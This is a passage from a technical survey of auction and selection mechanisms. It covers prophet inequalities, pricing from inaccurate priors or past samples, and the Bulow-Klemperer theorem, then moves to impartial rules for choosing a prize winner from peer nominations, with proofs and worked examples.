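The entries with a known prior hold on average over inputs and require independent buyers, while those in the last column hold for every input, averaged over the mechanism's own randomness. The prior-free mechanisms also assume that buyers can answer demand queries, which ask for their favourite bundle at given prices and can be hard to compute. *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010) shows that if buyers can report only what a particular bundle is worth, any universally truthful mechanism that loses a factor smaller than about √m needs exponentially many queries, even when buyers have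 diminishing returns. With demand queries, nobody has shown that a constant factor is impossible without a prior, so the prior's advantage in the table may partly reflect what researchers have yet to find.

### Constraints that defeat a full prior

In some problems, even a seller who knows every distribution cannot obtain a constant fraction of the prophet's value. Suppose a contractor can work in only one of 3,125 towns. Each town has five possible clients, each worth 1 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise. All five are worth 1 in a given town with probability 1/3,125, so the prophet finds such a town 63 per cent of the time, and almost always finds one with at least four clients worth 1. The prophet's average is about 4.63. The contractor commits to a town by accepting a first client, and the other four are worth at most 0.8 in total on average, so the contractor expects at most 1.8 in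 any order of arrival.

With g clients per town, each worth 1 with probability 1/g, the contractor's expected total is less than 2 and the prophet's is nearly g. The example needs about gᵍ towns, so g can grow only like log n/log log n, where n is the total number of clients. Babaioff, Immorlica and Kleinberg published an example of this kind in 2007. Zhang and Zhang (2026) proved in *Optimal Prophet Inequality for Unions of Easy Systems* that having to choose between k alternatives reduces the guarantee by at most a factor of order log k/log log k, if each alternative on its own has a constant-factor guarantee. Unless a few large values dominate, the seller commits in advance to the alternative most likely to yield at least half the benchmark.

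*Tight Bounds for Downward-Closed Prophet and Secretary Problems* (Zhang, November 2026) settled the general case up to constant factors. The only assumption about the constraint is that a seller who can serve a group of buyers together can also serve any part of that group. When buyers arrive in the worst order, a seller who knows the prior loses a factor of order log² n/log log n, whereas one without a prior loses a factor of n. In random order, both lose a factor of order log n, so knowing every distribution improves the guarantee by at most a constant factor. A seller who knows the prior and chooses the order loses only a factor of order log n/log log n, and the contractor's problem shows that this loss is unavoidable.

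The order matters because the seller does better by deciding on large values first. In Zhang's hardest examples, small values arrive before large ones, and accepting a small value restricts which large ones the seller can accept later. Zhang uses error-correcting codes so that different combinations of large values share few small ones. A seller who accepts many small values has therefore almost fixed the later choices before seeing what they are worth, while a seller who waits gives up the small values.

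## Auctions with a sample, an average or no distribution

So far, this report has assumed that a seller with a prior knows it exactly. The economist Robert Wilson objected in 1987 that theories of trade rely too heavily on such knowledge, for example by assuming that everyone knows the probabilities of one another's values. He argued that the theories would come closer to practice only by repeatedly weakening this kind of assumption. Truthful mechanisms answer part of his objection, because bidders need not know anything about their rivals. But the seller still uses the distribution to set prices, and real sellers have at best an estimate of it.

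### Acting on a wrong prior

Suppose one buyer's value is at most H, and the seller's belief about the probability that the value is below x is wrong by at most ε, for every x. This largest error is called the Kolmogorov distance. A price r earns r(1 − F(r)), so the seller misjudges the revenue of any price by at most Hε. Let r̂ be the best price under the seller's belief and r* the truly best one. Then

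true revenue of r̂ ≥ believed revenue of r̂ − Hε ≥ believed revenue of r* − Hε ≥ true revenue of r* − 2Hε.

The middle step holds because r̂ is best under the belief. The loss from the mistake is therefore at most 2Hε. *Pandora with Inaccurate Priors* (Banihashem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three steps for a searcher who pays to open boxes with random contents. With n boxes and values in [0,1], the loss is at most of order nε.

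*Posted pricing and prophet inequalities with inaccurate priors* (Dütting and Kesselheim, 2019) shows how such errors affect posted prices when the seller wants to maximize value. For buyers with identical distributions and values in [0,1], its guarantee falls from 0.745 to 0.745 − 5nε/M, where M is again the expected highest value. With 100 buyers and M close to 1, an error of 0.001 per buyer reduces it to about 0.245. *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (2023) gives a simpler bound for a stricter measure of error. If no event's probability is wrong by more than δ, the value that posted prices achieve falls by at most δ times the largest possible total value. The bound also covers a seller who assumes independence when the values are slightly correlated.

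For a single item, the proof of the prophet inequality shows how errors in the price affect the guarantee. If a price p sells with probability q, the expected result is at least pq + (1 − q)(M − p). A seller who aims for p = M/2 but misestimates M gets at least the smaller of p and M − p, so overestimating M by 20 per cent leaves a guarantee of 0.4M. A seller who instead aims for q = 1/2 gets at least the smaller of qM and (1 − q)M. Any price between these two targets also guarantees M/2, so an error that keeps the price in that range does not weaken the guarantee.

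The two targets give different results when the prior misses rare, very high values. Suppose a seller believes that 1,000 buyers have values uniform on [0,1], but each buyer in fact has a value of 1,000,000 with probability 1/1,000. The expected highest value, M, is then about 632,000. Half of the seller's estimate of M is 0.4995. One of the first few buyers usually accepts that price, so the average value of the buyer who gets the item is about 2,000, or 0.3 per cent of M. The price that the seller expects to sell half the time is 0.9993. Ordinary buyers seldom accept it, so the item is often still available when a buyer with a very high value arrives. The average is then about 76 per cent of M, counting an unsold item as zero.

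With n buyers, an error of ε per buyer changes the probability of a sale by at most nε, so aiming for q = 1/2 guarantees (1/2 − nε)M however high the values are. This guarantee vanishes when ε reaches 1/(2n), and no other rule avoids the problem entirely. *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time* (Kehne and Kesselheim, 2025) shows that for identical distributions an error of order 1/n can make a prior nearly useless. With an error that large, about one of the n buyers has a value that the prior does not account for, and that value may be the highest.

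A seller who doubts the prior can hedge. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025) studies buyers with identical distributions who arrive at random times between 0 and 1. The seller rejects everyone until time s, and from time t onwards sells to the first buyer whose value is the highest so far. Between s and t, the buyer's value must also be high enough according to the prior. If the prior is badly wrong, this extra condition may exclude nobody or everybody. The seller then follows the secretary rule with a waiting time of s in the first case and t in the second, which finds the best buyer with probability s · ln(1/s) or t · ln(1/t). With s = 0.168 and t = 0.613, both probabilities are 0.30, and the seller gets at least 0.30 of M whatever the error. Kehne and Kesselheim proved that no rule can guarantee both 0.745 of M when the prior is right and 1/e of M when it is wrong.

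### One past value as the price

A seller may have data on past buyers without knowing the distribution of their values. In the earlier example with uniform values, charging a new buyer the value of one past buyer earned two thirds of the best possible revenue. Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan gave a geometric proof that this price earns at least half for every regular distribution.

Let R(q) be the revenue from the price that sells with probability q. For regular distributions, R is a concave curve. If the seller uses a past value as the price, that value comes from the same distribution as the new buyer's, so its probability of selling is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The average revenue is therefore the area under the curve. The best revenue is the curve's peak, R(q*). Because the curve is concave and never negative, it lies on or above the triangle with corners (0,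 0), (q*, R(q*)) and (1, 0). That triangle has base 1 and height R(q*), so the average revenue is at least half the best revenue.

Hartline gives a distribution for which the bound is exact. If Pr[v ≥ p] = 1/(1 + p), a price p earns p/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p rises. The revenue curve is the straight line 1 − q, and the area under it is 1/2.

The method can fail badly when the distribution is not regular. If a buyer's value is 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and 0 otherwise, the best price earns 1 on average. The past value is nearly always 0, so charging it earns 0.001 on average.

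*Making the Most of Your Samples* (2014) shows that no fixed formula for turning one past value into a price guarantees more than half of the best revenue for all regular distributions. A seller who randomises can do better, but *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* (2018) reports an improvement of only five billionths of the best revenue. Charging slightly less than the past value gives a larger gain if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate. This means that the correction (1 − F(v))/f(v) in the virtual value never rises with v, as is true of uniform, normal and exponential distributions.

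The method extends to several buyers with different distributions. If the seller knows the highest value at one earlier sale and offers it to everyone as a price, the revenue is at least half that of a second-price auction with the best single reserve, according to *Beyond Regularity* (2024). This guarantee holds under a condition somewhat weaker than regularity. Getting close to the optimal auction takes far more data. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization* (2019) shows that about n/ε³ past values from each of n regular bidders, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to earn a 1 − ε fraction of the best revenue. For five bidders and a loss of 10 per cent, that is thousands of values from each bidder.

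### One past value from each buyer

When the goal is to maximize value instead of revenue, one past value from each buyer gives the same guarantee as the full prior. Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg (2019, *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples*) proved that if a seller charges everyone the highest of these past values, the expected value of the sale is at least half the expected highest value among the buyers. This holds for any order of arrival and doesn't require regular distributions.

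Each buyer has a past value and a present one from the same distribution. We can therefore imagine that someone first draws two numbers for each buyer and then flips a coin to decide which is the present value. List all the numbers from the highest down as w₁, w₂, and so on, and let wₖ be the first whose buyer already appears higher in the list. The coins for the numbers above wₖ are independent. If they are all past values, wₖ must be a present one, so the prophet's average is

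w₁/2 + w₂/4 + … + wₖ₋₁/2ᵏ⁻¹ + wₖ/2ᵏ⁻¹.

Now suppose w₁, …, wᵢ are present values and wᵢ₊₁ is a past one. The price is then wᵢ₊₁, so whoever buys has a value of at least wᵢ. This happens with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ if i is below k − 1, and with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ if i = k − 1, since wₖ is then certain to be a past value. The seller's average is therefore at least

w₁/4 + w₂/8 + … + wₖ₋₂/2ᵏ⁻¹ + wₖ₋₁/2ᵏ⁻¹.

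Twice this amount exceeds the prophet's average by (wₖ₋₁ − wₖ)/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is never negative.

Receiving a larger set of past values can weaken the seller's guarantee if the values are not labelled by buyer. Ezra (2024) proved that the factor of 1/2 is then unattainable. With labels, the seller could keep one value per buyer and ignore the rest. If the seller must set the price equal to the value at a fixed position in the ranking of the unlabelled values, the best possible guarantee is 0.433.

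When the distributions are identical or the order is random, more data from each buyer helps. In Feng and colleagues' comparison of known results for identical distributions, one past value per buyer gives a guarantee of 0.671, while a total number of past values that grows more slowly than the number of buyers gives no more than the secretary rule's 1/e. Andrés Cristi and Bruno Ziliotto showed that the seller can get as close as desired to what the full distributions allow, using a number of past values per buyer that depends only on how close the seller wants to get.

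### One past valuation for bundles

For many items and subadditive buyers, one past draw from each buyer guarantees a much smaller constant factor. *A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations*, from November 2026, proves a guarantee of 1/120 of the expected best total, even if an opponent chooses the buyers' order after seeing every valuation.

The construction adapts Correa and Cristi's scores and thresholds but uses past buyers instead of imaginary ones. The simplest version uses three past valuations per buyer, two of them to simulate rivals. To find a buyer's tentative bundle, the seller picks one of these two at random for every other buyer and computes the best allocation. The items in the bundle then get random scores that depend only on the buyer's valuation and the bundle, not on any prior. The third past valuations set the thresholds, and real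 buyers compete against these for the unsold items in their tentative bundles. A general reduction then replaces the three past valuations with one, which weakens the guarantee by a factor of 4.

The scores exist by the minimax theorem and, according to the paper, were proposed by the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra. Finding them can take exponentially many questions about a buyer's valuation. The seller must also see each valuation, so the rule is not a truthful mechanism. For XOS buyers in a known order, Rubinstein and Singla gave a truthful mechanism that guarantees nearly 1/2 using order log log m past valuations per buyer, where m is the number of items. With only one past valuation per buyer, their truthful mechanism loses a factor of order log log m.

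### Knowing only the average highest value

The price M/2 uses a single number from the prior, the mean M of the highest value. In October 2026, Feng and colleagues examined how well a seller can do with that number when buyers arrive in a more favourable order. Their seller knows M and the number of buyers, but nothing else about the distributions. The buyers' individual means do not determine M. If ten buyers each have a mean value of 1, M is 1 when every value is certain, but about 9.6 when each value is 100 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise.

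When the distributions are identical, the seller lowers the price over time on a schedule fixed in advance. A price that falls in a straight line from M to 0 guarantees 0.6906 of M, and a better-shaped schedule guarantees 0.7419. No schedule fixed in advance can guarantee more than 0.74197. Earlier work had reached only 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, from the same information. The best guarantee with full knowledge of the distribution is 0.7454, which is higher by less than 0.4 per cent of M. Feng and colleagues also proved that even a rule that responds to earlier values must fall short of 0.7454 by some constant amount.

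For buyers in random order, their schedule guarantees 0.6902. Li's rule also uses only M and achieves 0.7005, the best known guarantee even for sellers who know every distribution.

| What the seller knows | Worst order | Random order | Identical distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every distribution | 0.5 | 0.7005 | 0.7454 |
| The mean highest value, M | 0.5 | 0.7005 | 0.7419 |
| One past value from each buyer | 0.5 | 0.635 | 0.671 |
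| Nothing about the distributions | 1/n | 0.368 | 0.368 |

These are the best known fractions of M, but M can be hard to learn. In the example with the rare values of 1,000,000, most records of past buyers would give a poor estimate of it.

Knowing one average can also be enough to earn near-optimal revenue. *Optimal Pricing For MHR and λ-Regular Distributions* (Giannakopoulos, Poças and Zhu, 2018) shows that when many bidders share a distribution with a monotone hazard rate, a single price computed from the expected second-highest value earns nearly as much as Myerson's auction. The shortfall shrinks slowly as the number of bidders n grows, roughly like ln ln n/ln n.

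### One more bidder

A seller who doesn't know even the average of bidders' values can look for another bidder. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996 that if bidders' values are independent and share a regular distribution, a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n. In the earlier example with uniform values, a second-price auction earns 5/12 with two bidders and the best reserve, and 1/2 with three bidders and no reserve.

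René Kirkegaard's short proof, which Hartline reproduces, compares the second-price auction with another truthful auction for the same n + 1 bidders. The comparison auction runs the optimal auction on the first n bidders and, if the item remains unsold, gives it to the last bidder for free. It therefore always sells the item and earns exactly the optimal revenue from n bidders. The second-price auction must earn at least as much, because it gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value and so earns the most of any auction that always sells. In the uniform example, the comparison auction gives the item away a quarter of the time and earns 5/12.

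The theorem also gives a guarantee for a seller who cannot find another bidder. With n bidders, the second-price auction earns at least the optimal revenue from n − 1 bidders. That is at least a fraction 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue from n bidders, because a seller with n − 1 bidders could simulate the missing one and lose only that bidder's share of the payments. The seller therefore earns at least 90 per cent of the optimal revenue with ten bidders, and at least half with two, without knowing the distribution.

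The guarantee for two bidders is equivalent to the result about one past value. Each bidder faces the other's value as a price, so the auction earns twice what a seller earns from one buyer by using one past value as the price. Both results need regularity for the same reason. The guarantee also assumes that the new bidder's value comes from the same distribution as the other's, so it doesn't justify recruiting people with little interest in the item.

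With two bidders, other auctions guarantee slightly more than half of the optimal revenue. One randomizes between the second-price auction and offering the item to the higher bidder at a multiple of the lower bid, which guarantees 0.524. In 2026 Jerry Anunrojwong raised this to 0.525 with an auction that sometimes sells to the lower bidder, and no auction can guarantee more than 0.556. If the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, the second-price auction guarantees 0.715, and no auction can guarantee more.

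With k copies for sale, the seller needs k extra bidders to match the optimal revenue. Without them, the auction guarantees only a 1 − k/n fraction of it. If there is a copy for everyone, the auction earns nothing, since nobody has to outbid anyone. Tim Roughgarden and two co-authors showed in 2012 that the seller can still guarantee half the optimal revenue by offering only about half as many copies as there are bidders.

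### No distribution at all

For digital goods, such as a film download, researchers have also found guarantees that hold for every list of values, but no truthful auction can guarantee a constant fraction of the simplest single-price benchmark. Suppose four buyers have values 1,000, 6, 4 and 3. The benchmark is 1,000, but the price for the highest bidder can depend only on the other three bids, which give no reason to set a price near 1,000. This is the earlier problem of a single buyer whose value has an unknown scale.

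The standard remedy is to count only prices at which at least two buyers would buy. In this example, the adjusted benchmark is 12. For the earlier values of 12, 6, 4 and 3, the benchmark stays at 12, because two sales at 6 earn as much as one sale at 12. The adjusted benchmark is still demanding, because a seller who knew a common prior and charged everyone its monopoly price could beat it only when exactly one buyer would have bought.

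Goldberg and colleagues found the limit on what any truthful auction can guarantee by drawing each value independently from the equal-revenue distribution, where Pr[v > x] = 1/x for every x ≥ 1. A truthful auction with n buyers then earns at most n on average. With two buyers, the benchmark is twice the lower value. The lower value exceeds x with probability 1/x², so its mean is 1 + ∫₁^∞ dx/x² = 2. The benchmark therefore averages 4, while the auction earns at most 2 on average, so no truthful auction can guarantee more than half the benchmark with two buyers. The second-price auction guarantees half because it always earns the lower value.

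With three buyers the best possible factor is 13/6, and it rises towards about 2.42 as the number of buyers grows, so a seller without any distribution can secure about 41 per cent of the benchmark. Chen, Gravin and Lu (2014), in *Optimal Competitive Auctions*, proved that auctions achieving these factors exist for every number of buyers. They did so by showing that the equal-revenue distribution is the hardest prior for every benchmark that never falls when a value rises.

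Their proof does not construct the auctions, and the best explicit auction known at the time had a factor of 3.12. Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan (2013), in *On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods*, proved that the simpler random-split auction described earlier is always within a factor of 4.68 of the benchmark. Researchers conjecture that the true factor is 4, and an example with two buyers shows that it cannot be lower. If their values are 1 and just over 1, the benchmark is 2. The random split separates them half the time, and the auction then makes one sale at a price of 1. Otherwise it earns nothing, so its average revenue is 1/2, a quarter of the benchmark.

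## Choosing a member of the group without a prior

In a truthful auction, a bidder's own report never affects the price that bidder faces. A group choosing one of its own members similarly needs to keep each member's report from affecting whether that member is chosen, but without using prices.

Suppose that n people may each nominate any number of the others for a prize, and the organiser wants to give it to whoever gets the most nominations. Each nomination can be drawn as an arrow pointing at the nominee, so the number of nominations a person receives is called their in-degree. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, assume that each person has an honest opinion about which of the others deserves the prize, and a selfish interest only in whether they win it themselves. Under an impartial rule, nobody's nominations affect their own chance of winning, so nobody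 has a selfish reason to hide their opinion.

The problem arose as early as classical Athens, where citizens could vote to expel a fellow citizen from the city. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) point out in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* that a citizen who feared expulsion had reason to vote for another likely target.

### Why counting the votes invites manipulation

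National team captains help choose FIFA's best male footballer of the year, and a captain may also be a candidate. In the 2021 award, which combined the votes of captains, coaches, journalists and fans, Robert Lewandowski beat Lionel Messi by 48 points to 44, according to Goal's *Revealed*. Sports Illustrated's *How National Team Captains, Coaches Voted for FIFA Best Player Awards* (2022) reports that Lewandowski, as captain of Poland, put Jorginho first and Messi second, which helped his closest rival. Messi, as captain of Argentina, voted for Neymar, Kylian Mbappé and Karim Benzema, according to Eurosport. He may have preferred them, and two were his club team-mates, but a vote for Lewandowski could only have hurt his own chances.

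No way of breaking ties removes this incentive. Suppose Clara, David and Emma have one vote each. Clara votes for David, David for Emma and Emma for Clara, so all three tie, and the tie-break picks Clara. If Clara thinks Emma deserves the prize and votes for her, Emma wins with two votes, so Clara does better by voting for David. If the tie-break favours David or Emma instead, that person can gain from a dishonest vote in the same way.

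Some organisations try to reward honest voting instead of ensuring that it cannot hurt the voter's own chances. Fischer and Klimm, in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, describe a US National Science Foundation programme in which grant applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and an applicant's own chances depended partly on how well their reviews agreed with others'. The scheme is deliberately not impartial, and Fischer and Klimm call it debatable whether it gives the right incentives.

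### No deterministic rule guarantees a fraction

A deterministic impartial rule cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest number of nominations. Alon, Fischer and colleagues prove this in *Sum of Us* (2009) with two people who nominate each other. The rule has to pick one of them, say the first. If the second person withdraws their nomination, impartiality means this cannot change whether they win. The first person therefore still wins with no nominations, while the second has one.

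Choosing several winners does not help, even if the rule leaves out only one person. Suppose an impartial rule must choose k of n people, with k less than n, and let Zoe be someone it leaves out when everybody abstains. Consider the 2ⁿ⁻¹ situations in which each of the others either nominates Zoe or abstains. If the rule guarantees any positive fraction, it must choose Zoe whenever she has a nomination, since nobody else has any. So it chooses her in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 situations, an odd number. It chooses each other person in an even number of situations, because the situations form pairs that differ only in that person's vote, and an impartial rule chooses the person in both or in neither. The total number of choices is therefore odd. But the rule chooses k people in each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ situations, so the total must be even, and the rule cannot guarantee any positive fraction.

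### One compulsory vote each

These proofs rely on people being able to abstain. Holzman and Moulin studied groups in which everyone must nominate exactly one other person and looked for impartial rules close to an ordinary vote count.

Under their rule, called plurality with default, the organiser names a default winner in advance and ignores that person's vote. Anyone else wins by beating every rival in a pairwise comparison, where the organiser leaves out the votes of the two people being compared. If nobody beats every rival, the default winner gets the prize. The rule is impartial because people's votes don't affect their own comparisons. But the default winner can win without any votes, and can lose the prize by getting an extra vote. Suppose the fifth of five people is the default winner. The first and third vote for the second, while the second and fourth vote for the first. The first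 two people tie, so the default winner gets the prize. If the third person votes for the default winner instead, the first person beats the second and wins.

A simpler rule, majority with default, gives the prize to anyone with more than half of the counted votes, or to the default winner if no one has that many. At most one person can have a majority. When no one does, the highest count is at most about n/2, so the default winner falls short of it by at most that much.

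Holzman and Moulin also designed rules that spread influence more evenly. The rules divide the group into districts, such as the fields of a learned society. Anyone with a majority in their own district becomes a local winner, and everybody else's votes then choose among the local winners. A default winner is still needed if no one wins a majority in any district.

That is unavoidable, because Holzman and Moulin proved that no impartial rule for single votes can meet both of two modest conditions: the winner always has at least one vote, and a person with everyone else's vote always wins. Majority with default satisfies only the second. Giving the prize to whomever a fixed member nominates satisfies only the first, and it may pass over a person with n − 1 votes for one with a single vote. Its worst-case ratio is therefore 1/(n − 1), and no deterministic rule has a better one.

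### Choosing at random

Alon and colleagues turned to randomised rules. In their random partition rule, the organiser flips a coin to put each person in one of two groups, and counts only nominations from the first group to the second. The member of the second group with the most counted nominations wins. The rule is impartial because members of the first group cannot win and the second group's votes do not count. It resembles the random-split auction for digital goods.

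Let Δ be the highest number of nominations anyone has. A person with Δ nominations is in the second group with probability 1/2, and on average half of their nominators are in the first. The winner has at least as many counted nominations as this person, so the winner has at least Δ/4 nominations on average. The rule does no better than this when there is only one nomination among many people, because the organiser counts it only if the nominator is in the first group and the nominee is in the second, which happens with probability 1/4.

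Fischer and Klimm doubled the guarantee with the permutation rule. The organiser calls people one at a time in random order and keeps one of them as the provisional leader. Everyone else called so far can no longer win, so the organiser can safely count their nominations. A newcomer takes the lead if they have at least as many counted nominations as the leader. The old leader can then no longer win, so their nominations count too.

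*A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) gives a short proof that the winner has at least Δ/2 nominations on average. Suppose the organiser calls j of the top person's nominators before the top person. When the top person's turn comes, at least j − 1 of these nominations count, since only the current leader's nomination can be excluded. If the top person takes the lead, all j then count. If not, the leader must already have at least j. The leader's count never falls, so the final winner has at least j nominations in both cases. Since the order is random, j is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to Δ, and averages Δ/2.

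No impartial rule guarantees more than half the maximum number of nominations in expectation. Suppose again that two people nominate each other and anyone else abstains. Any lottery selects at least one of the two with probability at most 1/2. If that person withdraws their nomination, their probability stays the same because the rule is impartial, but they now have the only nomination in the group. The expected number of nominations for the person selected is then at most 1/2, while the maximum is 1.

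The permutation rule makes it hard to keep votes anonymous, because the organiser must look at them person by person. It also doesn't prevent collusion, since impartiality only stops people from gaining by misreporting on their own. Alon and colleagues showed that if a rule must also prevent any coalition from misreporting in a way that benefits all its members, it cannot guarantee more than 1/(n − 1) of the highest count. Picking a member at random, without a vote, guarantees 1/n of it.

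### When the ratio is misleading

The worst cases for both lotteries contain a single nomination, which is unrealistic for an election. Compulsory voting alone improves the guarantees. Cembrano and colleagues proved that when each member must cast one vote, the permutation rule guarantees exactly 2/3. They also found a slightly better rule, which guarantees 0.669, and showed that no rule can guarantee more than 0.724.

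The bounds improve much more when the top person has many nominations. According to Bousquet and colleagues, the permutation rule's guarantee then approaches 3/4. It does not reach 1 because the organiser may call the top person early, when few of their nominations count. To avoid this, Bousquet and colleagues proposed a slicing rule. The organiser draws a small random sample of people, who cannot win, and uses their nominations to estimate everyone else's popularity. The organiser then goes through the others in slices, from the least to the most popular, so that the likely winners come last. If the top person has enough nominations, the winner has nearly as many on average. The number needed depends on the accuracy wanted but not on the size of the group.

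*Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2019) therefore proposes the gap between the winner's nominations and the most-nominated person's as a better measure than their ratio. A rule whose gap grows more slowly than n may still have a poor ratio in elections with few votes, but its winner is close to the best in relative terms when the top person receives a large share of the possible votes. The slicing rule is one such rule, with a gap of at most order n^(8/9).

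### A jury that cannot win

Caragiannis and colleagues improved on this with a simple lottery. The organiser draws a name at random k times, putting it back each time, and the people drawn form a jury. The prize goes to the person outside the jury with the most nominations from jurors, with each juror's nominations counted once for every time they were drawn. Jurors cannot win and nobody else's nominations count, so the rule is impartial.

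One source of loss is that the top person may be on the jury. This happens with probability at most k/n and loses at most n nominations, so it adds at most k to the average gap. Another is that someone with up to k fewer nominations than the top person may win, which adds at most another k.

The third is that the jury may prefer someone much less popular. Suppose a rival has more than k fewer nominations than the top person. Then each draw gives the top person an average advantage of at least k/n votes over the rival, so the expected lead after k draws is at least k²/n. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random terms is likely to stray from its average, shows that the rival catches up with probability at most e^(−k³/(2n²)). There are at most n such rivals, and each would cost at most n nominations. The average gap is therefore at most

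2k + n² · e^(−k³/(2n²)).

A larger jury judges more accurately but is more likely to include the best candidate. If k is about (4n² ln n)^(1/3), the last term is at most 1, and the gap is of order n^(2/3) ln^(1/3) n. For a group of a million, the jury has about 38,000 places and the bound is about 76,000 nominations, or less than 8 per cent of the group. For a group of 1,000, the bound is about 600, so the guarantee is weak.

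When everyone must cast exactly one vote, a random jury of about √n people is enough, because it only draws up a shortlist. The shortlist contains everyone the jurors vote for who is not a juror. The winner is the shortlisted person with the most votes from people not on the shortlist. With k jurors, the shortlist has at most k people, so ignoring their votes removes at most k votes from the person with the most votes overall. That person misses the shortlist only if they are on the jury or none of their supporters is, and the latter is unlikely if they have many more than n/k supporters. When k is about √n, the average gap between the highest vote total and the winner's is of order √n.

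No rule of this type can do better if the organiser draws the jury without looking at the votes. If some person has a probability of at least 1/√n of being on the jury and everyone else votes for that person, the average gap is about √n or more. If instead everyone's probability is below 1/√n, a person with √n/2 supporters has no supporter on the jury at least half the time. The average gap is then about √n/4 or more if nobody else has more than one vote.

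### Without randomness or a prior, the gap can be n − 1

Organisers may prefer a deterministic rule, which does not leave the prize to chance. But when people can nominate as many others as they like, no known deterministic rule guaranteed a gap smaller than n − 1, the largest possible. Caragiannis and colleagues proved only that the gap under any such rule must sometimes be at least three nominations. In their later paper on prior information, they wrote that where the best achievable gap lies between these bounds is "a tantalizing open question".

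Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* that for every deterministic impartial rule, there is a case in which one person is nominated by everyone else, yet the rule selects nobody or someone with no nominations. In a group of n people, the gap between the highest number of nominations and the number received by the rule's choice is then n − 1. By this worst-case measure, no deterministic rule is better than never awarding the prize.

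Their proof considers nominations that follow a ranking with ties. Sort the people into tiers, and let everyone nominate all the others in their own tier and everyone in the tiers above. People in the top tier then have n − 1 nominations each, and only a person alone in the bottom tier has none. Suppose, for contradiction, that a deterministic impartial rule always selects someone with at least one nomination in these cases. We can then change the winner's nominations in one of two ways:

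- If the winner is alone in a tier, let them also nominate everyone in the tier just below. They have now joined that tier.
- If the winner shares a tier, let them withdraw their nominations of the others in it. They are now alone in a new tier just above.

Only the winner's own nominations have changed, so the same person still wins. Applying the procedure again restores the old ranking, so the procedure sorts all the rankings into pairs, and their number must be even. But the number of rankings is odd, because turning a ranking upside down pairs it with a different ranking, except for the one in which everybody ties. With three people, for example, there are 13. Therefore, no such rule can exist.

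Compulsory voting barely helps if people can still nominate as many others as they like. Always choosing one of a fixed member's nominees guarantees the winner one nomination, which reduces the gap to n − 2. Cembrano and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule does better. If nobody may nominate more than k others, their argument shows only that the gap can be at least k, so a much better rule might exist when each member has one vote.

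### Two thresholds for single votes

When each person has one vote, a rule that awards the prize only to someone with more than half of the votes is impartial, because two people cannot both qualify. Its gap is at most n/2. To reduce the gap, the organiser must lower the threshold, but then several people may qualify and their votes can affect one another.

Ignoring the votes of everyone who qualifies creates a new problem. Suppose Clara and David vote for each other, and Clara's vote lifts David over the threshold. The organiser then ignores David's vote, so Clara loses a vote she would have kept by voting for someone else.

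Cembrano and colleagues' solution uses a lower threshold t and a higher threshold T:

1. Delete the vote cast by the person with the most votes, and update the counts.
2. Move on to the person with the most remaining votes among those whose own vote still stands, and do the same. Stop when none of these people has at least t votes.
3. Give the prize to the person with the most remaining votes if they have at least T. Otherwise, nobody wins.

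A fixed order of names breaks any ties. A person with enough votes to win always has their own vote deleted in the end, but until then it may still affect the order of the deletions. This can start a chain reaction that changes whether somebody else reaches t, and so whether that person's vote counts. Cembrano and colleagues proved that a chain that changes whether the voter wins must involve different people with at least t, t + 1, and so on up to T votes, as well as the voter, who has at least T. Since there are only n votes, the rule is impartial if

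t + (t + 1) + … + T + T > n + 2.

The extra 2 is there because the proof compares two sets of votes, before and after one person changes their vote.

At most n/t people can have t or more votes, so the deletions remove fewer than n/t of the most popular person's votes. If nobody wins, that person has fewer than T votes left, so the gap is less than T + n/t. With t close to √n and T close to √(3n), the conditions for impartiality hold and the gap is at most √(8n). For 10,000 voters, the bound is 282 votes, compared with 5,000 for the majority rule.

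The rule also works when people can nominate several others, but the guarantee weakens. If each person can nominate up to about √n others, the gap is of order n^(3/4).

| Nominations per person | Gap without randomness | Average gap with randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | at most √(8n) | at most order √n |
| Any number, at least one | n − 2, unavoidable | at most order n^(2/3) ln^(1/3) n |
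| Any number, including none | n − 1, unavoidable | at most order n^(2/3) ln^(1/3) n |

Organisers who want neither a lottery nor a limit on nominations need some information about the votes in advance, such as a full prior or just a guess at who will be most popular. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) study such guesses in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, where the organiser selects up to k people. For large k, their rule achieves nearly the whole benchmark if the guess is right and about 1 − 1/e (63 per cent) of it if the guess is wrong.

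## Models of voter behaviour and the choice of a fixed winner

A full prior for an election gives a probability for every possible combination of votes. If ten people may each nominate any of the other nine, there are 2⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to estimate a probability for each. In their paper on prior information, Caragiannis and colleagues use three simpler kinds of prior, all of which assume that voters are independent. As in their paper, the group from here on has n + 1 members, so each member can receive at most n nominations.

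### Three models of the votes

In the opinion poll model, the organiser knows how likely each voter is to nominate each possible set of candidates. These probabilities might come from a survey of how different types of voter behave, such as members of different fields in a learned society. One voter's nominations may depend on each other. For example, someone who nominates Clara may be more likely to also nominate her co-author David. The model also covers groups in which everyone nominates exactly one person.

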